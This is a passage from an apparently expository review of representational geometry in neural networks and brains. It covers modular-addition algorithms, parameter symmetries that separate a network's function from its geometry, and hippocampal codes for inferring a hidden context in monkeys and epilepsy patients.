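*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these circular networks use the same general method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, the remainders of a number modulo 7 and 13 determine its value modulo 91. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the value is 10. In a network that adds modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so its response gives information about that remainder. If the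 modulus is 67, which is prime, there are no such exact groups, but the neuron still responds most strongly to a particular set of numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set, and with enough frequencies only the correct answer is in every set.

The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n. If m frequencies are drawn at random, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, provided that

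m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90 per cent chance that the correct answer scores 5 and every other answer scores less than 4.5. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with n in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. They also found that replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy under a wide range of training settings.

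Under this argument, clocks and pizzas can still be two ways of carrying out the plan. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, make the stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock, as originally described, does not occur in practice.

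Their argument starts from the input to a first-layer neuron before the ReLU, which is approximately

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′), with θₐ = 2πfa/n and θ_b = 2πfb/n,

where f is the neuron's frequency. If the two phases φ and φ′ are equal, this expands to

cos φ · (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ · (sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

The two bracketed terms are twice the coordinates of the pizza midpoint. Every neuron with that frequency computes a weighted sum of these two quantities, so the neurons' values together form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the weighted sums depend on all four separate sines and cosines, and the values form a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case produces the clock's circle of sums.

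Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues first examined a clock network and a pizza network from the 2023 study. They plotted one frequency group from each, and in both, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and the plot showed a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs, according to their appendix: the two kinds of transformer, a network that adds the two points without attention, and one that receives them side by side. They recorded the pair (a, b) that most activated each neuron. When a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal, where a = b.

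The maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.034 between the resulting distributions for the two kinds of transformer. It was larger between the side-by-side network and each kind of transformer, at 0.17 and 0.20. The small difference between the transformers was still statistically significant.

A third test counted the holes in the activity patterns. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops around an enclosed cavity. In 100 networks of each design at each of three depths, the patterns in the first layers of both kinds of transformer were mostly discs, and those in later layers were discs or circles. In the side-by-side networks, the patterns changed directly from a torus in the first layer to a circle. The method tends to miss small holes, so some of the apparent discs in the output were circles.

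This is good evidence against the first step of the clock story, in which attention produces the circle of sums before the hidden layer. It is weaker evidence that the two kinds of transformer are the same in other respects. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the 2023 measures, they found a discrepancy of 0.77 in gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.21 in distance irrelevance. They still concluded that the transformers were very close on all the measures. The two populations do overlap, so neither measure can classify every network correctly. They also found a few first-layer neurons in the ordinary transformers that responded to the sum a + b, as one would expect if attention did some multiplying.

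### How many algorithms?

The disagreement is partly about what has to match for two networks to count as using the same strategy. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its pattern of scores, because several different circuits can produce the factor that depends on a − b. McCracken and colleagues define an algorithm as the overall strategy of a whole network. The geometric work uses the shape of the activity as its criterion. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues infer directly that representations with equivalent shapes are equivalent. These criteria differ in *grain*, the amount of detail that has to match.

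| What has to match | The two kinds of transformer | A transformer and a side-by-side network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all pairs | same | same |
| Overall plan of combining frequencies | same | same |
| Holes in first-layer activity | mostly same | different |
| Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance | often different | different |

The third row appears to conflict with the claim that all the designs share one solution, since a disc and a torus are not topologically equivalent. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reply that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, obtained by adding the coordinates of the two points, and they treat both as members of one family. But this projection loses information, because the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on the torus but coincide on the disc. A criterion that ignores the projection therefore misses the weakness that distinguishes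 the pizza.

Later work hasn't settled on one usage. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the 2023 paper for showing that several algorithms exist and the later work for unifying them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, kept the distinction and tested for it. They trained networks without attention to add modulo 31, using many learning rules. They warn that a good fit to one formula is poor evidence against the other, because clock terms explain 81 per cent of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and vice versa. They therefore checked whether adding pizza terms improved a clock fit. The improvement was very small, and distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every learning rule, so none of the networks was a pizza. But these networks received their two numbers side by side, so a test of their first-layer geometry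 might well have labelled them tori rather than clocks.

Sager and colleagues also found that networks they count as using the same algorithm can differ in how widely they spread the computation across neurons and in how quickly they learn a new task. Standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When they gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the figure rose to 254, and test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. These counts are based on outgoing weights, which can change without changing a network's function, so the researchers also removed neurons one at a time and confirmed that the computation was more evenly spread with equal signals. The concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, while the distributed ones were more robust to losing random neurons.

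A standard comparison of activity patterns would have missed this. Linear centred kernel alignment compares two networks' similarity matrices on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, concentrated and distributed networks, which have different circuits, were more alike (0.69) than concentrated networks that differed only in their random starting weights (0.57).

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows how the number of strategies counted depends on how finely they are distinguished, in a case where the strategies are known. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers and measured how hard it was to tell one program's transformers from another's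 by their representations, with higher scores meaning harder. The score averaged 0.43 for pairs of sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs of one sorting and one counting program. A strict threshold would therefore give six strategies and a loose one would give two, and both counts would correctly describe the programs.

Before using geometry to count strategies, a researcher has to decide which differences matter, and that depends on what the count is for. Distinguishing clocks from pizzas is necessary for predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing a circle, but the number of neurons in use is more informative for predicting how quickly it will learn subtraction. The purpose also matters when comparing the two monkeys in the stay-or-shift task. Both combined the cue with their memory of the last response, so at a coarse level they used one strategy. They count as using two only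 if it matters that one monkey's neurons grouped the cues by appearance and the other's by meaning.

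## Networks that compute the same function with different geometry

Clocks and pizzas differ in at least one step of their calculation, but two networks can have very different geometries even when they use the same information to produce the same output for every input. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved this for linear networks with one hidden layer in *Not all solutions are created equal*, and a later paper extended the result to nonlinear networks. This is the most serious objection to inferring a strategy from geometry, because the geometry can vary even when the strategy is the same.

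### A matrix between two layers

The networks that Braun and colleagues studied multiply an input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity, then multiply that by a second matrix W₂ to get the output:

ŷ = W₂W₁x.

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. The hidden activity, however, changes from W₁x to QW₁x. If the columns of H are the original hidden patterns, the similarity matrix (RSM) changes from HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH. These two matrices are equal if Q is a rotation or reflection, but generally differ for other choices of Q.

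The four-stimulus square shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network represents the stimuli as (x, y), with x for shape and y for colour, and chooses the button by reading the first unit with a weight of 1. Now multiply that unit's incoming weights by 10 and its output weight by 1/10. The patterns become (10x, y), with variances of 100 and 1, so the participation ratio is

(100 + 1)² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 1.02,

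down from 2. The network still presses the same button for every input.

Stretching the colour axis instead gives (x, 10y). The participation ratio is again 1.02, but the similarity matrix now reflects almost only colour, which the output ignores. The off-diagonal entries of the two stretched networks' matrices correlate at −0.48. A researcher who compared the two matrices would probably conclude that one network sorts by shape and the other by colour.

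Measures of abstraction can also change when the function stays the same. Stretching the square leaves CCGP for shape at 100 per cent, but slanting it can lower CCGP. If the hidden patterns are (x + y, y), the network can recover shape by subtracting the second unit from the first. A decoder trained on the red stimuli places its boundary halfway between (2, 1) and (0, 1), and then misclassifies the blue circle at (0, −1). Training on the blue stimuli leads to the same kind of error, so CCGP is 50 per cent, although the parallelism score is still 1.

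### Four families of solutions

Many pairs of weight matrices solve a task equally well, and Braun and colleagues described four families of such pairs. All four minimise the training error, and three also minimise a further quantity. In the table, X contains the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

| Family | Also minimises | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary |
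| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | unique |

Braun and colleagues illustrated the families with a task in which a network learns where 16 items belong in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The inputs are random vectors, so the hierarchy is present only in the target outputs. In the first two families, the hidden layer has to preserve the information that the readout needs, but its activity is otherwise almost unconstrained. They found weights that solved the task while the hidden activity, displayed as a grid of 16 units by 16 items, formed a picture of an elephant. The rich structure in this network's similarity matrix came from the elephant rather than the hierarchy.

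In the two minimum-norm families, the training data determine the geometry up to rotation. Individual units still look random, but the similarity matrix for the minimum representation norm reflects the hierarchy, while the matrix for the minimum weight norm mixes the hierarchy with the similarities among the inputs. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different similarity matrices even if each minimizes one of these norms.

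Networks can also compute different functions with the same hidden geometry. A network that reads the first unit of the square sorts by shape, and one that reads the second sorts by colour. Function and geometry are thus *doubly dissociated*, meaning that either can change while the other stays the same.

To see how this affects common analyses, Braun and colleagues took networks on random walks through the weights that solve a task. In the least-squares family, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start of the walk soon failed, although the network's own output stayed just as accurate. Neuroscientists have observed similar drift in the neural patterns of animals whose behaviour is stable. How well a regression predicted one network's activity from another's depended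 more on the networks' families than on whether they computed the same function.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

If networks can compute the same function with many different geometries, we need some other reason why brains and trained networks often have representations that reflect their tasks. Braun and colleagues considered three possible advantages of such representations, and only one constrained the geometry.

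Solutions to one task that also generalise with the lowest possible error to a second, unseen set of data can have nearly any hidden geometry. Robustness to noise in the inputs favours the least-squares family but again does not constrain the geometry. Both results hold because the error depends only on the product W₂W₁, and Q cancels out of the product.

Noise in the weights is different because it affects each layer separately. A single path through the network is enough to show this. Let the incoming weight be w₁ and the output weight w₂, with w₁w₂ = 1 and an input of ±1. If each weight has independent noise with a small variance s², the expected squared error is approximately

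s²(w₁² + w₂²).

The expected squared error from noise in the weights is 2s² when both weights are 1, but about 100s² when they are 10 and 1/10. The stretched network is therefore about fifty times more sensitive to noise in these weights, although both networks are equally sensitive to noise in the input. For whole networks, with suitably scaled noise, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Only solutions in the minimum-representation-norm family minimise this error. Because synapses fluctuate in strength, brains may benefit from such solutions.

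Braun and colleagues then tested nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on images of handwritten digits. They could reshape the hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the network's answer to any training image. They also altered trained networks in ways that preserve the output exactly, such as rescaling units or adding units with no output weight. The altered networks had the same test error as the originals without noise, but their performance deteriorated faster when noise was added to the weights. Networks with duplicated units were less affected than the other altered networks because the noise partly averaged out across the copies.

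### Two families that solve XOR

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, by Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, examines nonlinear networks with one hidden layer in more detail. It begins with a case where geometry does reveal something about the computation. The researchers trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units on XOR, using the same inputs (x, y) as the four stimuli. Of these, 296 reached near-zero error and fell into six types from two families. The table shows the hidden activity, in multiples of √2, for one type from each family.

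| Stimulus | XOR group | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | same sign | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Blue triangle | same sign | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | opposite sign | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red triangle | opposite sign | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |

Network A merges its representations of the red circle and the blue triangle, and network B merges its representations of the blue circle and the red triangle. The correlation between their similarity matrices is −0.03. The networks give the same answers to all four stimuli but compute different functions. At the untried input (0, 0), halfway between the four, A responds as it does to a red circle and B responds as it does to a blue circle. The geometry correctly predicts this difference in behaviour, which the training score does not show.

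However, a small change to network A can hide this difference. If we add copies of B's two hidden units to A, triple their activity and set their output weights to zero, A still computes exactly the same function, but the correlation between its similarity matrix and B's rises from −0.03 to 0.99.

### Adding, duplicating and scaling

Theiss and colleagues collected the known *parameter symmetries* of these networks, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every possible input. They proved that all of them affect the hidden activity through combinations of three operations and their inverses:

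- *Adding* a feature. The new units have zero output weight, or their effects on the output cancel.
- *Duplicating* a feature. Two copies of a unit can each take half of its output weight.
- *Scaling* a feature. A ReLU unit's incoming weights can grow by any positive factor if its output weights shrink by the same factor.

To see how these operations affect geometry, let v be the list of one unit's responses to all the inputs. The similarity matrix is the sum of vvᵀ over the units, so each unit contributes its own table of similarities. An exact duplicate doubles a unit's contribution, and scaling its activity by 10 multiplies the contribution by 100. Theiss and colleagues divide the sum into two parts:

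RSM = (γ₁f₁f₁ᵀ + γ₂f₂f₂ᵀ + …) + (γ′₁u₁u₁ᵀ + γ′₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …).

The first part is *essential*. Its features f come from the boundaries where the function bends, and every network related by the symmetries must represent each of these boundaries. The second part is *auxiliary*. Removing its features u would not change the function, provided the network's remaining weights are adjusted to compensate where necessary. The weights γ and γ′ are positive, and in a ReLU network scaling can give them any positive values.

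Adding a third unit that computes XOR as an auxiliary feature turns the square into the tetrahedron. For these inputs xy = |x + y| − 1, so the unit can output |x + y|, which differs from xy only by a constant. The patterns become (x, y, xy), and CCGP for shape drops to chance. The button presses stay the same because the new unit's output weight is zero.

The colour unit is also auxiliary, because the output reads only the first unit. The essential geometry of the button task is two points, one for circles and one for triangles. The square and the tetrahedron therefore differ only in information that the network doesn't use.

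Unused features may still affect what a network learns next. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that the relative strength of features in a network's representation influenced which ones it used when it learned a further classification. Two networks that now compute the same function may therefore respond differently after more training.

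### How far the geometry can move

Theiss and colleagues also asked how widely the correlation between a network's similarity matrix and a reference matrix, such as one from brain recordings, can vary while the network's function stays fixed. They proved that for ReLU and similar units, the range grows with every added hidden unit until it reaches its limits. These limits depend on the type of unit, the test inputs and the reference matrix, but are the same whatever function the network computes.

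If none of the inputs can be written as a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1, a network computing any given function can have a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference matrix. This condition usually holds when the number of inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, as in most experiments with images. For P inputs, the network needs at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum for the function. With 100 images, that is at most 4,949 extra units.

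This weakens the comparison of brains with template networks, since a template could match the brain through features that play no part in the strategy it is meant to represent. But the theorem is about which networks exist, not how often training produces one whose auxiliary features match brain data. Such a match seems unlikely unless the network is deliberately built to have it.

The theorem is also relevant to why different networks often develop similar representations. One explanation, the *contravariance principle*, is that difficult tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must resemble one another. Theiss and colleagues object that widening a network allows new geometries even when it computes the same function. If larger networks are used for harder tasks, the set of solutions need not shrink, so something other than difficulty must determine which solutions networks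 learn.

### A unique geometry at the minimum norm

One candidate is a preference for small weights. Theiss and colleagues studied the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among those that the symmetries connect. They proved that if these networks are wide enough and a further condition holds, they all have the same similarity matrix, and adding more units doesn't change it.

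At the minimum, the auxiliary part vanishes, because unused units would add to the sum without affecting the output. The relative sizes of the essential features are also fixed. Let β be the total output weight on a feature, after scaling each unit's incoming weights to length one. The feature contributes to the similarity matrix in proportion to the length of β, which also measures how much the feature contributes to the function. The geometry at the minimum therefore reflects the computation. All six types of XOR network meet the conditions.

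The further condition is necessary because a ReLU unit can be active on either side of its boundary, and for some functions different choices of side give the same norm. For example, the "tent" function rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It has two minimum-norm geometries with three to five hidden units, and a continuous range of them with six or more. According to Theiss and colleagues, the minimum-norm geometry is guaranteed to be unique if the activation function has a linear component (as ReLU does) and the products of each β with its feature's direction are linearly independent.

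Minimising hidden activity instead of incoming weights can also fail if a unit is inactive for every tested input. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − 2) and the researcher tests only the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Increasing the unit's incoming weights adds no hidden activity, so its output weight can shrink towards zero indefinitely, and no minimum exists.

The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and a list of symmetries that may be incomplete. Any missing symmetries would strengthen the dissociation between function and geometry, because they would add ways to change the geometry without changing the function. But they would weaken the uniqueness result, since two networks could compute the same function without being connected by the listed symmetries, and each could have its own minimum-norm geometry. Deeper networks may also be able to divide the computation among layers in different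 ways.

### Where training ends up

Training often penalises large weights, which pushes networks towards the minimum weight norm. Without such a penalty they may never get there. In a linear network trained by gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the quantity

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ

never changes. It has to be zero at the minimum weight norm, so any imbalance between the layers at the start is permanent. This gives a precise reason why two networks can learn the same function and still keep the marks of different initial weights.

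Ordinary training uses *stochastic gradient descent*, which takes larger steps and estimates each one from a random sample of the data. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, approximate its effect as an extra penalty on the squared gradient of the error. They prove that in deep linear networks this penalty selects a single geometry, up to rotation and overall scale. Any hidden layer of one network then matches any hidden layer of another, even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed versions of the inputs. Almost all the weights that minimise the error lack this property. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports the predicted match between every pair of layers in two six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed images of digits.

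In a two-layer linear network with equally noisy target outputs, the squared gradient reduces to a weighted sum of the squared hidden activity and the squared output weights. Stochastic gradient descent would then favour the same geometry, up to scale, as robustness to noise in the weights.

Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that destroy the match. One is a penalty on large weights, which can select a unique geometry for each network. That geometry depends on the format of the inputs, so two networks that receive different versions of the same data no longer match. Transforming the target outputs also destroys the match. It is therefore not enough to know that training favours "small" solutions, because different pressures favour different small solutions. In practice, large models are far from a perfect match. Ziyin and Chuang cite an alignment of around 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect,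 although those models also differ in architecture and training data.

Features that matter equally for a network's answers can explain very different shares of the variance in its representations. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks that learned two unrelated classifications of the same 32 binary inputs. The easy task was to report the value of one input, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks did both perfectly on new data, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. In representational similarity analysis, these networks looked much like networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

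The gap arose partly because the networks learned the easy feature first, and training them on the hard one first narrowed it. The hard feature also has several possible representations that no linear transformation can convert into one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. Penalties on large weights generally didn't remove the bias. These results don't contradict the minimum-norm theorem, since the networks had several hidden layers and nobody showed that they had reached a minimum. The theorem also concerns a feature's contribution to the function, which is not the same as its importance for answering correctly. Still, the results show that half of what a network has learned can account for only a small part of its geometry.

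### Redundant activity in motor cortex

Testing whether brains use the least energy-intensive of several equivalent patterns is harder, because researchers rarely know which patterns are equivalent. Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, solved this problem by defining the readout themselves. Three macaques controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface, which converted the activity of 85 to 94 units in the motor cortex into cursor velocity. The analysis used the ten dimensions in which the units varied together most. Two dimensions moved the cursor, and the other eight had no effect on it.

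Each monkey used one readout and then learned a second. The researchers tried to predict the activity in the eight dimensions that were irrelevant under the second readout. They scored each prediction from 0 per cent for a perfect match to 100 per cent for a complete mismatch.

| Hypothesis | Error |
|---|---|
| Fewest possible spikes | 73.2% |
| Smallest deviation from a baseline pattern | 30.9% |
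| Same relation to the relevant activity as under the first readout | 13.4% |

Because the number of trials was limited, even an ideal hypothesis would have had an error of about 6.7 per cent. The last hypothesis was the best in 41 of 42 sessions. When a dimension stopped affecting the cursor, its variance fell only slightly, far less than either of the first two hypotheses predicted.

This is good evidence against rapid selection for fewer spikes, but it doesn't rule out slow selection of the kind the theorems describe. The monkeys learned the second readout within a single experiment, whereas the changes in prefrontal geometry that Wójcik and colleagues observed took weeks. The monkeys also had no control over the readout weights, which are part of what both minimum-norm rules minimize. There is some indirect evidence for selection for lower activity over longer periods, since networks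 with moderate noise and a moderate penalty on activity came closest to matching those prefrontal changes.

The geometry of motor cortex activity was also much more constrained than the theorems require. A network can add or rescale unused features without affecting its output, but the monkeys' irrelevant activity remained tied to the relevant activity, even though the task didn't require this. If such ties are common, a brain may be able to produce only a small subset of the geometries compatible with its behaviour, and these may not be the most efficient ones.

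## Abstract codes in people who infer a hidden context

Networks that compute the same function can have different geometries, so only experiments can show whether the geometries found in brains go with differences in behaviour. In the stay-or-shift study, nobody tested the prediction that one monkey would transfer its rules to new cues better than the other. Reversal tasks do include a test of generalisation, because the correct responses to several stimuli change at once, without a cue, and some subjects can work out the new response to a stimulus before they have tried it.

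### Relearning and inferring

In one version of the task, each of four pictures calls for a left or right button press, and a correct press earns a large or a small reward. Every so often, all four correct responses flip. The two sets of responses are the *contexts*, for example:

| Picture | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | left, large reward | right, large reward |
| B | right, large reward | left, small reward |
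| C | left, small reward | right, small reward |
| D | right, small reward | left, large reward |

Each context contains every combination of response and reward size, so neither reveals the context. The subject has to infer the context from which responses have recently been correct.

After a switch, a subject who *relearns* treats the pictures separately and makes at least one error on each. A subject who *infers* makes one error, concludes that the context has changed, and gets the other three pictures right the first time they appear. These first appearances are the *inference trials*. Later in the block, both subjects can give the same correct answers.

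An abstract code for context would suit the second strategy. Suppose the activity pattern for each picture is

r = p + k·d,

where p depends on the picture, k is +1 in one context and −1 in the other, and the direction d is the same for every picture. Whatever a readout learns about context from one picture then applies to the others.

However, this code is not enough to choose a button. Pictures A and C always share a response, as do B and D, so the correct response is the XOR of context and picture pair. A linear readout can compute it only if some neurons mix these two variables.

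### Monkeys that already knew the task

Bernardi and colleagues trained two macaques on a similar task, in which they responded by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. In each context, only two of the four images led to a drink. The context switched after 50 to 70 trials. The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong, but they were above chance the first time each of the other three appeared, which is evidence that they inferred the new context.

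The researchers recorded 414 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 629 in the hippocampus, a temporal lobe structure important for memory. Before the image appeared, the reward and action in question were those of the previous trial, and afterwards they were those of the current one.

| | Hippocampus | Dorsolateral prefrontal | Anterior cingulate |
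|---|---|---|---|
| Context, before the image | abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Reward, before | abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Action, before | decodable, not abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Context, after the image | abstract | decodable, not abstract | very weakly abstract |
| Reward, after | abstract | abstract | abstract |
| Action, after | abstract | abstract | abstract |

After the image appeared, a linear decoder decoded the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal neurons with about 90 per cent accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that these neurons may have been mixing context with the image to reach a decision, but the decision happened too quickly to analyse separately.

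They also compared correct trials with errors, using activity from before the image appeared. On error trials, CCGP for context was significantly lower in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, but not significantly. This difference in significance may not mean that errors are linked to the format of the context code in particular, because in the two frontal areas CCGP and decoding fell by nearly the same amount, and the decoding estimates were about three times as variable. The monkeys may simply have had less information about the context when they made mistakes.

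Both monkeys were proficient before recording began, so the study has no relearners to compare them with. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that a subject could infer without representing context, by using a large look-up table of possible trial sequences.

### Patients who did and did not infer

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) compared people who inferred a hidden context with people who did not. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025) describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 17 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains to monitor their seizures.

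The patients saw pictures of a person, a macaque, a fruit and a car, and earned 25 or 5 cents for a correct press. The context changed every 15 to 32 trials, and each session used new pictures. The researchers discarded 6 of the 42 sessions, in which the patient performed at chance even on trials that needed no inference. The other 36 yielded recordings from 2,694 neurons in six brain areas, including 494 in the hippocampus.

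The researchers then divided the sessions by accuracy on the first inference trial after each switch, which was significantly above chance in 22 sessions ("inference present") but not in the other 14 ("inference absent"). On trials that needed no inference, patients performed well above chance in both groups and were highly accurate by the end of each block. The main results also held in a subset of sessions matched for accuracy on these trials, so they don't just reflect how well the patients had learned the responses.

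The division is rough because a session had at most 15 switches between blocks. With 15 switches, a patient needs 12 correct answers to pass a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Someone with a 70 per cent chance of answering each trial correctly would fail about 70 per cent of the time. These errors would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller rather than create a false one.

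In the inference-absent sessions, the researchers couldn't decode context across all the pictures from hippocampal activity. In the inference-present sessions, they could decode both context and picture pair (A and C against B and D), and both codes were abstract. Shattering dimensionality rose from 0.57 to 0.62, so the hippocampal code became more abstract without losing dimensions. No other area had an abstract code for context while the picture was on the screen, but the anterior cingulate cortex had a weaker code for context before the picture appeared.

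In the monkeys' hippocampus, the abstract variables were context and action, rather than context and picture pair. Courellis notes that action and picture pair can't both have high CCGP. If context and pair form a square with two conditions at each corner, "left" and "right" each occupy two diagonally opposite corners. When one "left" and one "right" condition are left out, a decoder that compares the averages of the remaining conditions will get both of the missing ones wrong. Inference can therefore occur with different geometries. Courellis suggests that the difference may come from the species or from the use of recognisable pictures instead of fractals.

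### A change in format

Analyzing individual pictures gives better evidence that the format of the code mattered. For a single picture, a decoder told the contexts apart with 63 per cent accuracy in inference-absent sessions and 67 per cent in inference-present sessions, and the difference was not significant. But a context decoder trained on one picture and tested on another was significantly more accurate in inference-present sessions than in inference-absent ones. The test for this difference compares six pairs made from the same four pictures. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the p-value of 0.012 overstates the strength of the evidence.

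The responses of single neurons help explain the change. For each picture-selective neuron, the researchers checked whether its firing rate went up or down between contexts for each picture. They scored the neuron 4 if all four changes were in the same direction and 0 if they were evenly split. The average score in the hippocampus was 1.8 in inference-absent sessions and 2.9 in inference-present sessions. Random directions would give an average of 1.5, so without inference, the way context changed a neuron's response to one picture was nearly unrelated to how it changed the response to another.

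In the inference-present sessions, a decoder could identify the context before the picture appeared on correct trials but not on error trials. Its accuracy on error trials was close to chance. If the patients had been confident in the wrong context, accuracy should have been below chance, so the result fits uncertainty or lapses of attention better.

### Before and after an explanation

After the first session, the researchers told every patient to notice which pictures went together, and explained that the correct responses to those pictures usually changed together. The second session began about four minutes later, with new pictures. Twelve patients did well enough on the non-inference trials in both sessions to be compared. Three inferred in both sessions, five only after the explanation, and four in neither.

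In the five people who began to infer, context became decodable and abstract in the hippocampus. The share of hippocampal neurons that responded to context rose from 6 of 75 to 17 of 93. The p-value of 0.027 for this increase matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. The four who never inferred showed no such change, so hearing the explanation was not enough to produce it. In the three who inferred from the start, the parallelism score for context was high in both sessions, but CCGP was not significant in either. Courellis attributes this to the small amount of data.

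Ueli Rutishauser, one of the researchers, says in the Zuckerman Institute's account of the study that verbal instruction produces hippocampal representations very similar to those learned from experience. The account describes volunteers who learned the rules only through instruction, but the patients had already practised for a whole session and still had to learn the responses to the new pictures by trial and error. Since every patient heard the explanation, we can't tell how many of the five would have started to infer through practice alone.

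### Learning to switch after one outcome

Seeing how geometry changes as animals learn to infer requires recordings from the learning period, which Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues reported in 2026 in *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning*. Macaques judged the direction of a stimulus while the reward context alternated unpredictably between favouring leftward and rightward choices. Early in learning, the animals took several trials to adjust to a switch. Once trained, they changed both their choice bias and their reaction times after a single unexpected outcome.

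In the lateral prefrontal cortex, activity for different amounts of evidence lay along a curve, and a change of context shifted this curve mainly along the axis that coded the evidence. In a simplified version,

position = e + b·k,

where e is the evidence for "right", k is +1 when the context favours right and −1 when it favours left, and b is the size of the shift. A fixed readout that chooses "right" whenever the position is above zero will then favour the better-paid side. With e = −0.1 and b = 0.3, for example, it chooses right in one context and left in the other.

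This geometry wouldn't necessarily count as abstract. A context decoder trained on trials with e = 0 has its boundary at zero. When e = 1, the two contexts are at 1.3 and 0.7, so the decoder assigns both to the same context and CCGP is at chance, although the parallelism score is 1. The real curves may also have moved in other directions that would help a decoder, but the example suggests that an animal could infer a context and act on it without a separate direction for context in this area.

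As the monkeys learned, their prefrontal activity moved between the two curves more quickly after a switch. Recurrent networks trained on the task showed the same shifts. These results link the neural change to learning more directly than a comparison between different patients can. But any activity that reflects the monkey's bias would move faster once the bias changed faster, whether or not the geometry made inference possible.

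### Attention, reward and understanding

These results are correlations, so something else could cause both the geometry and the inference. For example, an attentive patient might infer more often and also have clearer neural signals. But generally clearer signals are an unlikely explanation, because picture identity was about equally decodable from the hippocampus in both groups of sessions. Hippocampal firing rates did differ. They were 60 per cent lower in the inference-present sessions, or 32 per cent lower without a few sessions with unusually high rates. The geometric results remained when the researchers matched the firing rates.

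Reward expectation is also an unlikely explanation for the patients' context code, since each context had the same mix of large and small rewards. Patients who infer the context win more often, but in both contexts. Reward expectation is harder to rule out in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, where the context was defined by which side gave more reward.

Task understanding is the hardest alternative to rule out. Someone who realises that all the responses flip together has a reason to track the context and can also infer the new responses. The abstract code in the hippocampus might then be a by-product of this understanding, while other brain areas do the inferring. The explanation patients received between sessions can't settle this, because it could have changed their understanding, which then changed their hippocampal geometry.

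### Interfering with the hippocampus

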